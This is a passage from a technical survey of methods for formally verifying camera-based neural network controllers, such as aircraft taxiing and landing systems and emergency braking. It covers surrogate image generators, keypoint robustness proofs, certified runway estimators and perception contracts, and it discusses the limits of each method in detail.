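The earlier method's converged set is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling. All three methods prove that the aircraft settles near the centreline, so in this case the improvement makes the result more precise without changing the conclusion. The generator is the same type of surrogate, with the same latent range of −0.8 to 0.8, so the tighter result is no closer to covering the images from a real camera.

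### Braking and the cost of rounding

Precision made more difference in the emergency-braking test, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle ahead. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The controller acts 20 times a second. One version of the surrogate and controller uses convolutional layers, the usual design for image networks, and another adds transformer layers. The transformer version's generator outputs 24 times as many values as the taxiing generator.

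Using composition without unrolling, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that was almost stationary and almost 60 m from the obstacle. This is because the method rounds the computed set up to whole cells at each step. At 0.3 m/s, a car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The next step then starts from that whole cell, so the computed set advances by another 60 cm. After 5 seconds the set reaches the obstacle, although the car could have moved no more than 1.5 m.

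Unrolling two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to unroll more steps because the network became too large.

Slowing the controller to 10 decisions a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, and slowing it to 5 a second reduced it to 3.5%. The car became easier to verify because it moves further in each step, so there are fewer roundings per metre. But it also became slightly less safe, with 4.4% more cells leading to simulated crashes at the slowest rate. A designer who judged controllers only by the share of cells proved safe could therefore choose the less safe one.

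This generator has four latent numbers, and Cai and colleagues let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. The numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can translate that range into a range of weather or lighting. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers the surrogate.

### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues remove the latent vector. Their deterministic world model takes only the state and produces a single 96 by 96 greyscale image. They argue that a latent vector tends to make a generator's images more varied, whereas verification requires the set of images to be as small as the real camera allows.

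Geng and colleagues train the image model to match real images, with extra weight on the pixels that affect the controller's action. They find those pixels by sliding a blank patch across each image and recording how much the action changes. They also train the model so that the controller responds to a generated image as it does to the real one.

Tests of the model used the braking car in the driving simulator CARLA and three standard control tasks, CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum. The model's average image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than that of a GAN with a two-number latent vector, and the computed range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. On CartPole, removing the latent vector reduced the width of that range from 0.963 to 0.015, even without the second training objective.

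A deterministic model suits the three exercises because the renderer draws each image from the state alone, so any variation that a latent vector adds is spurious. On the taxiway, however, images with the same offset and heading can show either a dash or a gap. A deterministic model must produce one image for both cases, and it would tend towards a blend that the camera never produces. The reachable set would then be narrow partly because it left out real variation.

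A drawback of the second training aim is that it fits the surrogate to the controller under test. When Geng and colleagues gave this aim 1,000 times its usual weight, the controller's actions stayed accurate, but the image error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the aim. Even at the usual weight, training minimises an average, so a surrogate can match the real controller's actions well on average and still miss a few rare images to which the controller reacts badly.

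The certificates apply only to the surrogate. Geng and colleagues measure its error but leave a statistical bound on that error to future work. On unseen test images of the braking task, the controller's braking command differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations from 20 starting states, the surrogate's states differed from the original loop's by an average of 4.45% of each variable's range, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. Even the original loop in that comparison used the stored image with the nearest distance instead of a new image.

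### Splitting cells by their effect on the action

The second part of Geng and colleagues' method decides how to divide the starting states into cells. If a cell remains undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, the cut should follow the boundary between them, which they estimate from 1,000 simulated runs. A cell can also remain undecided when all its states are safe but the computed set is too loose to prove it. A different cut may then help.

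Cutting the cell along its widest dimension may do little to narrow the range of images, so Geng and colleagues use simulations to choose the dimension. For each dimension, they try cutting the cell in half and simulate one run from the centre of each half. They add up the differences between the controller's actions along the two runs, then cut along the dimension with the largest total. The simulations only guide the cuts, and each verdict still comes from a sound calculation on the surrogate.

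The cart's speed in CartPole shows why whole runs matter. A single image doesn't show the speed, so the speed doesn't affect the first action, but it changes the cart's position in the next image and therefore the later actions. With the new rule, 8.18% of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88% when the program halved every dimension.

The braking car was harder to verify. The starting set covered distances from 6 to 8 m, speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s and a range of brake strengths, and each run lasted 2 seconds. The new rule did better than all the others but left 55.55% of the set undecided when time ran out. Across the four tasks, Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of the excess width to the image generator and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. The share from the image generator and controller was larger in bigger cells.

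### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a deterministic model ignores the variation that makes vision hard to verify. They keep latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. The simulator records these quantities with every training image, and the network learns to reproduce the image from the state and the recorded values. A box of latent values then represents a specified range of physical conditions.

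The state controls the geometry of the image, while the latent numbers rescale and shift its channels. This suits changes in overall appearance better than objects whose position varies, such as a vehicle on the runway. Akinwande and colleagues don't use the controller's responses to train the image model. Their model reproduced unseen images more faithfully than the taxiing and braking GANs, which had up to 130 times as many parameters.

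They also combine several kinds of analysis. They first run random simulations to look for crashes in each cell, then apply forward bounds, finer splitting and unrolling to the cells that remain. If any are still undecided, the program works backwards from the crash states to show that the computed set cannot lead to them. On the grayscale braking problem, with the original GAN, this settled every cell, including the 38% that earlier work had left undecided, though some of those verdicts are "unsafe". On the colour version, with the new surrogate, it settled over 80% of cells.

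The taxiing experiment tested only how well the model reproduces images, so it adds no proof about an aircraft. The braking proofs also let the lighting change independently at every step, although Akinwande and colleagues hold it constant within each training run. Varying the lighting this way adds impossible sequences, as with the runway dashes, but it cannot make the proofs unsound for the surrogate.

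### Moving parts of a picture

Some approximate image models need no training. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects and describes how each one moves in the image as the state changes. In CartPole, for example, the cart slides and the pole rotates.

For each object, a tool called DeepG computes linear bounds on every pixel's colour and on a mask that marks where the object is. A second calculation combines the layers. With one object in front of a background, a pixel's colour is

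Y = (1 − α) Y₀ + α Y₁

where Y₀ is the background colour, Y₁ is the object's colour and α is the mask, which is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't. The bounds remain functions of the objects' positions and angles, so they preserve some of the connection between the state and the image. A network checker then passes them through the controller, and the equations of motion give the next set of states.

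Estornell and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm), with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 4 to 26 seconds. The computed sets remained useful for several steps but loosened over time, and in Acrobot they loosened faster at the highest resolution. Each resolution had its own controller, so the larger image may not be the only cause.

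The method is sound if the picture consists of these moving parts. Estornell and colleagues note that real-world use would need a further guarantee linking simulation to reality. A landing would also need more complicated movements. As the pinhole-camera example showed, flying sideways moves the near end of the runway further across the image than the far end. This requires slanting the flat picture, which no combination of sliding, rotating and resizing can do. Flying towards the runway requires a change of perspective.

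### Bounding every view of a scanned scene

A Gaussian splat scene represents a place as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, which software fits to photographs taken from many angles. To draw a view, the program projects the blobs onto the image, which accounts for perspective, and blends their colours from front to back.

In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute bounds on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. Ordinary linear bounds work for most of the rendering steps, but not for sorting the scene's blobs by distance. If a small camera movement could change their order, a simple calculation may count several blobs as the front one, which pushes the pixel's upper bound towards white. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs to determine which hides which. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's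 red value from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the 0.574 found by sampling.

One test scene is an airport from the Gazebo simulator, with 878,217 blobs. For a camera that could move by 0.5 scene units either way along each axis, bounding a 160 by 160 image took 20 minutes. The average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was 0.64, out of a possible 1.73, while random sampling found an average gap of 0.07. For a rotation of 0.001 radians (0.06°) either way about one axis, the average gap was 0.40 from the bounds and 0.02 from sampling.

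A proof about the controller based on these bounds would have to allow for many images that no view of the scene produces. Narrower pitch ranges would tighten the bounds but take more runs. The landing conditions that Bougacha and colleagues declared for their runway detector cover 20° of pitch. Even at the present 0.002 radians per run, covering all 20° would take 175 runs, or 58 hours, for a single camera position.

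Li and colleagues did not connect the airport images to a controller, so their result does not cover landing or taxiing. A later version, *Abstract Rendering: Certified Rendering Under 3D Semantic Uncertainty* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), passes the bounds on to networks that take the images as input. This can prove how such a network responds to every view of the modelled scene from a range of camera poses, but not where an aircraft controlled by the network would go.

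## Proving how wrong a pose estimate can be

A proved limit on the estimator's error takes the image out of the closed-loop calculation. If the estimate is never more than ε from the true state x, the controller g acts on x + e for some unknown error e, and the next state is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), g(x(k) + e(k))), with ‖e(k)‖ ≤ ε

where f describes the aircraft's movement. Reachability tools can already handle such an unknown, because a gust of wind enters the equations in much the same way. The lateral-offset example worked like this, with ε = 3 m and no pixels.

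The result is somewhat loose because the calculation must allow sequences of errors that no real flight would produce. The limit on pose error must also hold in every state the control loop can reach. A 3 m limit proved only for offsets up to 15 m would not cover an aircraft that starts 20 m out.

Proving a limit on the pose estimate's error still requires a model of the camera, but the proof works on one image at a time and doesn't require a model of the aircraft's motion.

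### Proofs about networks that Boeing trained

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) checked two Boeing networks with a verifier called Venus. Venus turns a question about a network into linear constraints, some of them on whole-number variables, and searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. The method is complete, so it leaves a case unresolved only when it runs out of time.

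The first network is a detector that labels an obstacle as a vehicle, a person or something new. It has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Venus checked whether the label could change if every pixel changed by up to a given amount.

The second network helps aircraft land at airports without a control tower, but it does not use a camera. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and its output is the probability of a collision. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the aircraft abandons the landing. Venus resolved every case in under a second. With changes of up to 1.5 in every input, the network's decision stayed the same in all 50 safe situations and in 45 of 50 collision situations. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of the changed inputs describe situations in which the aircraft need not abandon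 the landing.

A later study, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the landing-camera setting. It extended Venus to a Boeing network that finds 16 keypoints on a runway: the four corners and twelve points on the painted markings. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million trainable parameters. It takes a 112 by 112 greyscale image and produces one heatmap per keypoint. The highest value in each heatmap marks that keypoint's position. A standard geometric method called perspective-n-point (PnP) then computes the aircraft's pose from these positions.

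Each row of the table covers 20 images. The time limit was two hours per image for the detector and three for the keypoint network.

| Network and type of change | Largest change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, every pixel separately | 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keypoints, brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
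| | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Keypoints, contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Keypoints, every pixel separately | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Changes in brightness and contrast are easier to check because a single number describes the whole change, whereas noise can alter all 12,544 pixels independently. The proofs against noise cover very little beyond the original photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the study doesn't specify, one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit camera is about 0.004. The largest noise level tested on the keypoint network is a quarter of that, and the level at which all 20 images passed is 100,000 times smaller than the largest.

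The network did better when the noise affected only small patches around the keypoints. With changes of up to 0.01, it was robust on every image for patches of size 2 and on none for patches of size 64.

The counterexamples are also hard to interpret. The property requires every keypoint to stay in the same pixel, so even a one-pixel shift counts as a failure. Kouvaros and colleagues expect such failures to introduce pose errors in use, but they don't report how far the keypoints moved or how much the pose changed. In SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an interview about the study, Kouvaros lists requirements on the whole system as future work.

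### From keypoint errors to pose errors

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the largest acceptable pose error. It calculates how sensitive the PnP result is to each keypoint, then gives each keypoint the largest window it can move in without exceeding the pose error limit. A neural network verifier must then prove that the highest value in each heatmap stays within its window. The case study estimates the pose of parked airplanes from overhead photographs, using 23 keypoints.

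They also replace independent pixel noise with blends of chosen images, such as a clear photograph and the same scene in bad weather, and the checker covers every mixture. Blending represents changes in brightness exactly and some other disturbances approximately.

Separate windows are stricter than necessary because some combinations of keypoint errors affect the pose estimate much more than others. In the pinhole-camera example, the near end of a runway 40 m wide and 1,000 m away is 40 pixels across. If both near corners shift one pixel to the right, the estimated lateral position changes by 1 m. If each shifts one pixel outward, the runway appears 42 pixels wide and the estimated distance, judged from that width alone, drops by 48 m. To keep the distance error under 10 m with separate windows, neither corner could move more than about 0.2 pixels, even though moving both together would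 do little harm.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore set one limit on the errors of all the keypoints together. They compute an over-approximation of the heatmaps the network can produce, then search it for a set of heatmaps whose highest points break the joint limit. If there is none, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the network may not be able to produce the heatmaps found. They report that this method still proved robustness under strict limits where separate windows failed.

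### Robustness and accuracy

Robustness around one image is a weaker property than the loop calculation needs. With F for the network and C for the camera's map from pose to image, the two properties are

robustness: F(I) stays close to F(I₀) for every image I close to I₀

accuracy: ‖F(C(ξ)) − ξ‖ ≤ ε for every pose ξ in a given range

Kouvaros and colleagues' definition of robustness compares the network's outputs only with each other. A network that mistakes a parallel runway for the correct one in the original photograph and in every similar image therefore counts as perfectly robust. Luo and colleagues' later methods avoid this problem by comparing the keypoints with their true positions, but only for images close to the chosen photographs.

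Even the view from a nearby pose can fall outside that set, because shifting a runway edge by one pixel changes some pixels by far more than 0.001. Blending photographs taken from two positions doesn't cover the poses between them, because it produces a double exposure rather than the view from halfway. Proofs about twenty photographs therefore don't limit the error over a whole approach, whatever the size of the network. Proving accuracy over a range of poses requires some model of C.

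### The certified runway estimator

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) use the geometric camera network from their 2022 paper to build an estimator with a bounded error. They treat each black-and-white image as the sum of the runway's edge lines and everything else, which they call noise. They then divide the aircraft's possible states into regions, each of which is a box in the image coordinates of a runway edge's two ends.

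Before the flight, the method over-approximates the set of runway images for each region by bounding how quickly each pixel can change with the state. This identifies the pixels that can never belong to the runway when the aircraft is in that region, and the region's spatial filter masks them out. The text surrounding the published formula requires the union of the region's images, which the 2026 version also uses. The formula itself multiplies the images together, which would keep only pixels that belong to the runway in every image.

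The spatial filter can leave stray objects that happen to lie in the right part of the image, so a second filter checks the shape of what remains. It uses the Hough transform, which describes a straight line by its perpendicular distance ρ from the image's origin and the angle θ of that perpendicular:

ρ = u cos θ + v sin θ

Geometry gives the range of ρ and θ for each region. The filter draws each permitted line and counts the pixels that differ from the masked image. A region passes if at least one line matches exactly.

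During flight, the estimator applies every region's filters to the camera image and selects the region that passes. An ordinary trained network then estimates the state from the masked image. If this estimate lies inside the selected region, the estimator keeps it. Otherwise, it uses the region's centre instead. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the network was trained, because the controller never receives an estimate from outside the selected region.

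Theorem 1 states that the error is at most

‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ 4 L_h δ

Here δ is half the width of a region, and L_h is the most the aircraft's state can change per unit of change in the image coordinates. Two points in the same region differ by at most 2δ in each of four coordinates, so the straight-line distance between them is at most 4δ. Multiplying that bound by L_h gives a bound on the distance between the corresponding aircraft states.

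The theorem assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like the runway and that no noise touches the pixels where the runway could appear from the correct region. The formal version of the first assumption is too weak because it only requires the noise as a whole to differ from every runway image. A second runway with a tree beside it would satisfy that, but the spatial filter for the second runway's region could blank out the tree and leave a perfect match. The guarantee needs the stronger condition that Santa Cruz and Shoukry give in words, that the scene contains only one runway. This condition can easily fail at airports with parallel runways. The second assumption is also hard to meet because real runways have lights and painted markings close to their edges.

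### The tabletop test

The test runway was 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. Santa Cruz and Shoukry viewed it with an event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness and so mainly pick out moving edges. The camera's height ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 m, its distance from 1.6 to 1.8 m and its pitch from 0.5 to 0.7 radians, with no lateral offset. They divided this set of poses into 27 regions. Building the filters took about 20 minutes per region, or 9 hours in total.

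The paper describes a recording of 1,320 images of the runway among other objects and shows two of them with numerical errors, 0.0777 and 0.045. It doesn't report the largest error over the whole recording or how often the estimator chose the correct region. It also doesn't give a value for L_h, so the theorem's limit can't be compared numerically with these errors.

The test range was so small that an estimator that ignored the image and always gave the middle of the range would have done well. Its error would have been at most 0.17, with metres and radians combined into one distance as in the theorem, and would have averaged about 0.10 if the states were spread evenly. The two reported errors are smaller, but two images are too few to show how much the tested estimator gains from the camera.

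Santa Cruz and Shoukry also relaxed the exact match that the proof relies on, in both examples taking the region with the fewest mismatched pixels. This is a sensible way to handle real images, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The test shows that the filters can pick out a known shape from clutter in which a standard Hough transform found several false lines.

A real approach would be much harder. The tabletop camera looked down steeply at a short, wide runway, whereas an aircraft on approach sees a long, narrow one at a shallow angle. In the pinhole example, moving the aircraft 100 m closer, 2 m further left and 6 m lower, and raising its nose by 0.07°, leaves the near end of the left edge in the same place in the image and shifts the far end by only 0.4 pixels. If a region contains both views, the bound on the distance error cannot be less than 100 m. The right edge would distinguish the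 two views, since its near end moves by more than 4 pixels, but the theorem uses four coordinates from a single edge.

The number of regions would also grow quickly. Dividing each of the four state coordinates into just 20 parts gives 160,000 regions, which would take one computer about six years at 20 minutes per region.

### A trained estimator with an error formula

Santa Cruz and colleagues (2026) take a different route to an error limit and estimate all six numbers of a pose. They generate images of a known flat object, train a network on them, and test it on a regular grid of poses. A formula then extends the result to the poses in between:

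error ≤ (d + η)(L_c L_e + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and d is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_c is an upper limit on how much the image can change per unit of movement, and L_e is an upper limit on how much the network's estimate can change per unit of change in the image. If up to n pixels are wrong, the limit on the pose error grows by L_e√n.

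The experiments used a slow-vehicle road sign and a set of runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 cm. The grid spacing was 50 mm and 5°, which gave 1.58 million poses for the sign and 5.83 million for the markings. All the images in this test were synthetic and uncluttered. The medians below come from random samples of the grid.

| Target | Median error | Largest error on the grid | Certified limit |
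|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | 57 mm, 1.7° | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° |
| Runway markings | 128 mm, 2.5° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

The limit for the runway markings is too loose to be useful. The camera was at most 600 mm to either side, 600 mm up or down, and between 1,200 and 4,000 mm away. Always guessing the middle of that range would give a straight-line position error of at most 1,637 mm, and the matching fixed guess for orientation would be wrong by at most 20°. An estimator that ignored the image could therefore guarantee smaller errors than the trained network. The limits for the sign are tighter than those of a fixed guess.

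A deeper problem is that no finite L_c exists, because pixels in a black-and-white image jump from 0 to 1. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_c to 1. The problem shows up in their proof that the system will detect the target, which uses a grid so fine that, according to L_c, moving from a pose to the nearest grid point cannot change any pixel. If that were true everywhere, the camera could cross the whole range in small steps without its image ever changing.

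The reported values of L_e don't fit the measured errors either. Two black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels differ by at most √307,200, or about 554, in the measure the theorem uses, so with the reported L_e of 0.165 for the sign, all the network's position estimates would lie within 92 mm of each other. Yet the network followed the sign over about a metre of distance with a median error of 57 mm. The constant is probably in different units from the error, in which case the certified figures in millimetres don't follow from it.

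In the remaining evidence, a very dense test on synthetic images, the network's errors were usually modest but occasionally large. Conventional geometric solvers were often more accurate when they worked. The best had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign but found a usable pose in only 84% of cases, while the network always produced an estimate.

For cluttered scenes, Santa Cruz and colleagues again use one spatial filter per region, but they replace the Hough filter with a comparison against generated images. If some clutter gets through the correct region's filter, the theorem guarantees only that at least one pose in a list of candidates is close to the true pose. A second runway could add another candidate, and the theorem does not determine which one the aircraft should follow. The real-image test uses the same 27 regions, pose range and number of frames as the 2023 test, with errors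 now shown for 12 frames. The network processed all 27 regions in about 4 ms on a desktop graphics card, so speed in flight is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Even a valid limit of this kind would suit a landing badly, because it is a single number for all poses. In the lateral-offset example, the final offset could not be guaranteed to be smaller than the estimator's error limit. A limit set by the most distant views would therefore restrict the accuracy that could be guaranteed at touchdown, where the runway fills the image and the estimate should be most accurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that predicts its own uncertainty for each image, but this prediction does not prove a limit on the error. The loop calculation needs a limit that varies with the aircraft's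 state, and fitting one to measured errors is easier than deriving it from geometry.

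## Fitting an error bound to data and verifying against it

To fit a perception contract, engineers run the perception system on sample images from many states and environments and compare its estimates with the true values. For each state, they choose a set that contains all or most of the estimates. These sets then replace the camera and network in the closed-loop calculation, as a proved error limit would. If the resulting reachable set meets the landing conditions, so does every flight on which the actual estimates stay inside the contract.

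The size of the network hardly matters when fitting the error bound, because the engineers only have to run the network. But no number of samples can prove that its estimates always stay within the bound.

### A set of allowed estimates

Write h(x, e) for the estimate that the perception system produces in state x and environment e, where e lists conditions such as the light level and fog. A contract M gives a set of allowed estimates for each state and environment. The system conforms to the contract if

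h(x, e) ∈ M(x, e), for every x and e in the declared ranges

With f and g again standing for the aircraft's movement and the controller, the next state can be any member of

{ f(x, g(z)) : z ∈ M(x, e) }

In the lateral-offset example, M was the range within 3 m of the true offset, whatever the environment.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) defines the contract as a function of state and environment, but the formula it fits to data doesn't use the environment, and later versions drop it as an input. The contract M_E(x) for a chosen set of environments E must therefore contain the estimates from every environment in E. Leaving out environments in which the network does badly allows a smaller M_E, which makes the proof easier.

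*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires that a contract contain the real estimates and that the loop be safe when the contract replaces the network. A very wide contract easily meets the first requirement but not the second.

The contract must cover every state the aircraft reaches, and those states aren't known until the reachable set is computed. The proof avoids circularity if the contract covers a rough outer range of states and the computed reachable set stays inside that range. The initial state is then in the range, so the first estimate conforms to the contract. The next state is therefore in the reachable set, and so also in the range, and the same argument applies at every later step.

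*Learning Based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* describes a contract that works in the other direction, a learned function that takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true state with high probability. A controller can use this contract in flight, when it has the estimate but not the true state. In experiments, a quadcopter with such a controller landed safely on a pad.

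### Letting the safety requirement set the size

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues fitted contracts for a car that follows a lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The car's perception system uses a network called LaneNet to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. They considered distances of up to 1.2 m and heading errors of up to 15°, and divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images, covering three types of road in daylight and at dawn.

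The contract in each cell is a ball of allowed estimates centred at A z* + b, where z* is the true value and A and b come from linear regression on the sample images. The centre therefore shifts with any steady bias in the network, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.

The radius comes from an optimisation program, not from the images. The program searches for the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller break the safety requirement from some state in the cell. The radius is just below the distance from the centre to that estimate, so the simplified loop is safe by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also confirmed that the loop is safe by running CBMC, a program checker, on the controller's C code.

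What remains uncertain is how often the network's estimates fall inside the ball. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision and measure it on random test images. If p̂ is the measured share among N independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

For 300 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 6.2 percentage points.

Several cells in the finest grid had a measured precision above 90%. Smaller cells helped because a linear formula fits the network better over a small range, and because a single difficult state limits the radius for its whole cell. Precision was very low near the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the tracking error was never allowed to grow, and a perfectly centred car can meet that requirement only if the estimate is exact. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a looser requirement, that the error stay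 below a fixed level. The low-precision cells in the middle disappeared, leaving only those in two corners of the grid, where the offset and heading error are both large.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the test images relate to the conditions a real car would meet. Yet they also conclude that the system is safe in cells with over 90% precision, reasoning that the contract there probably contains every estimate. That doesn't follow, since 90% precision allows the estimates for one image in ten to fall outside the contract. Each cell's statistical bound also has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so as many as 16 wrong bounds among the 160 cells would be unsurprising.

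### The landing system and its requirement

Li and colleagues apply the idea to an aircraft that flies a 3° approach from 2.3 km out and 120 m up. Its state consists of three position coordinates, heading, pitch and speed. A network finds keypoints on the runway, and the perspective-n-point method uses them to compute every state variable except speed. The tests use a prototype's actual perception code, but the aircraft and the images are simulated.

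The safety requirement is a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The aircraft must be inside the right box at each moment or abandon the approach. This is far more demanding than the requirement in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's 2022 test.

The simulated aircraft flies at 10 m/s, far below the landing speed of a typical light aircraft, and the published equations of motion don't include wind. The height equation also omits the speed, and the speed equation starts from the pitch; both appear to be misprints.

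*A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, 2023) describes a similar landing system, also built at the University of Illinois. Jia uses end-to-end simulated flights to test the system and find its safe operating conditions, so the results complement the proof by Li and colleagues but do not extend it.

### Fitting the contract

Li and colleagues fit the contract to data. Regression gives the centre M_c(x) of the allowed estimates. Quantile regression then gives the radius M_r(x), which a chosen share of the errors should stay below. For a share of 91%, the fit penalises a radius that is too small about ten times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount.

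The aim was for at least 90% of estimates to lie inside the contract, with a margin ε of 1% and a failure probability δ of 0.1%. The number of samples needed is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 34,500

and Li and colleagues used 40,000. In the final contract, 92.4% of estimates were inside.

The formula assumes the contract was fixed before anyone saw the samples, but here the samples determine the contract. The effect may be small with 40,000 samples and a simple formula, but a strict guarantee would need fresh test images or a different bound.

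An average also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in particular conditions. The remaining 7.6% of estimates could all come from one kind of lighting in which the network never conforms.

### Splitting states and dropping environments

The first contract usually has to cover too many lighting conditions for the proof to succeed, so Li and colleagues' algorithm, DAREPC, refines the problem in a loop. It starts by fitting a contract for all initial states and environments, then computes the reachtube with the reachability tool Verse.

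If the whole tube stays inside the required boxes, the algorithm accepts that set of starting states. If the tube is completely outside a box at some moment, every flight that conforms to the contract breaks the requirement, and the algorithm returns a counterexample. If the tube is only partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states in two, removes environments where the estimates are far from the truth, fits a new contract, and then checks both halves.

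A nominal environment, in which at least one flight is known to succeed, always stays in the set when other environments are removed. For the aircraft, this environment has an ambient light level of 1.0 and the sun at an angle of zero to the runway.

Li and colleagues prove that the loop ends if several conditions hold:

- The network conforms to every contract.
- As the environments shrink to the nominal one, the contract shrinks to the network's exact output.
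- The computed tube shrinks to a single flight as the starting states and environments shrink.
- The system either meets the requirement with some margin to spare or breaks it by some margin.

The condition on the contract is the hardest to satisfy. To test it, Li and colleagues fitted contracts to 80,000 stored samples after zero, three and six rounds of removal. Each contract lay inside the previous one, and the network's output in the nominal environment stayed inside all three. This shows that the contract shrinks, but not that it shrinks to a single point, which would require the regression formula to reproduce the network exactly in the nominal environment.

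Even when the loop ends, the theorem does not guarantee a minimum size for the remaining set of environments. In principle, the algorithm could report success for only a tiny range of lighting around the nominal condition.

The claim that the final contract is safe for all the starting states also has a gap. The algorithm may accept some states under an early contract and then refit the contract without checking those states again. This is harmless if each new contract lies inside the old one, as in the 80,000-sample test, but regression doesn't guarantee that. Rechecking the accepted states under the final contract would close the gap.

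### The lighting in which the landing passes

The aircraft study varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and the sun's angle from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6° to 34°). After 12 refinements, the algorithm verified the landing for some of these conditions. Those conditions amount to an operational design domain derived from the proof, whereas Bougacha and colleagues declared theirs in advance.

The verified region has an irregular shape. The algorithm removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed conditions with nearly nominal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, and a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the keypoints. At the same sun angles, it kept conditions with ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, where the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle would have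 missed both effects. The light levels are simulator settings, so someone would have to match them to measurements of real light before an airport could use the map.

The verified starting set is very small. It covers 10 m along the approach, 5 m to either side, and heights from 118 to 122 m, with almost no variation in heading, pitch or speed. By comparison, the 3° limit in Bougacha and colleagues' domain allows about 120 m to either side at this distance.

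Li and colleagues also tried a larger starting set, which contains the first and spans heights from 100 to 140 m. This time the algorithm returned a counterexample after splitting the states five times and reducing the environments eight times. All 30 simulated flights from the region it found violated the requirement. Since the algorithm never removes the nominal lighting, better lighting would not make these approaches meet the requirement.

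The other case study is a drone that flies through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory. Its starting positions fit in a cube 2 cm across.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Share of estimates required inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share measured for the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Environment refinements | 12 | 23 |
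| Flights in verified environments that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Share of estimates inside the contract on those flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights in removed environments that broke the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row suggests that the algorithm mostly removed environments that really were dangerous. The successful flights are weaker evidence, since 30 successes in 30 flights rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. One of the 30 aircraft flights left the computed reachable set but stayed inside the required boxes. A sound over-approximation would have contained that flight, but this one relies on a contract that some estimates violate.

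The drone fits the theory less well because it estimates its position with a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier estimates. The filter's output therefore depends on the flight so far as well as on the present state and environment. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by sampling along the planned path.

### A guarantee of convergence

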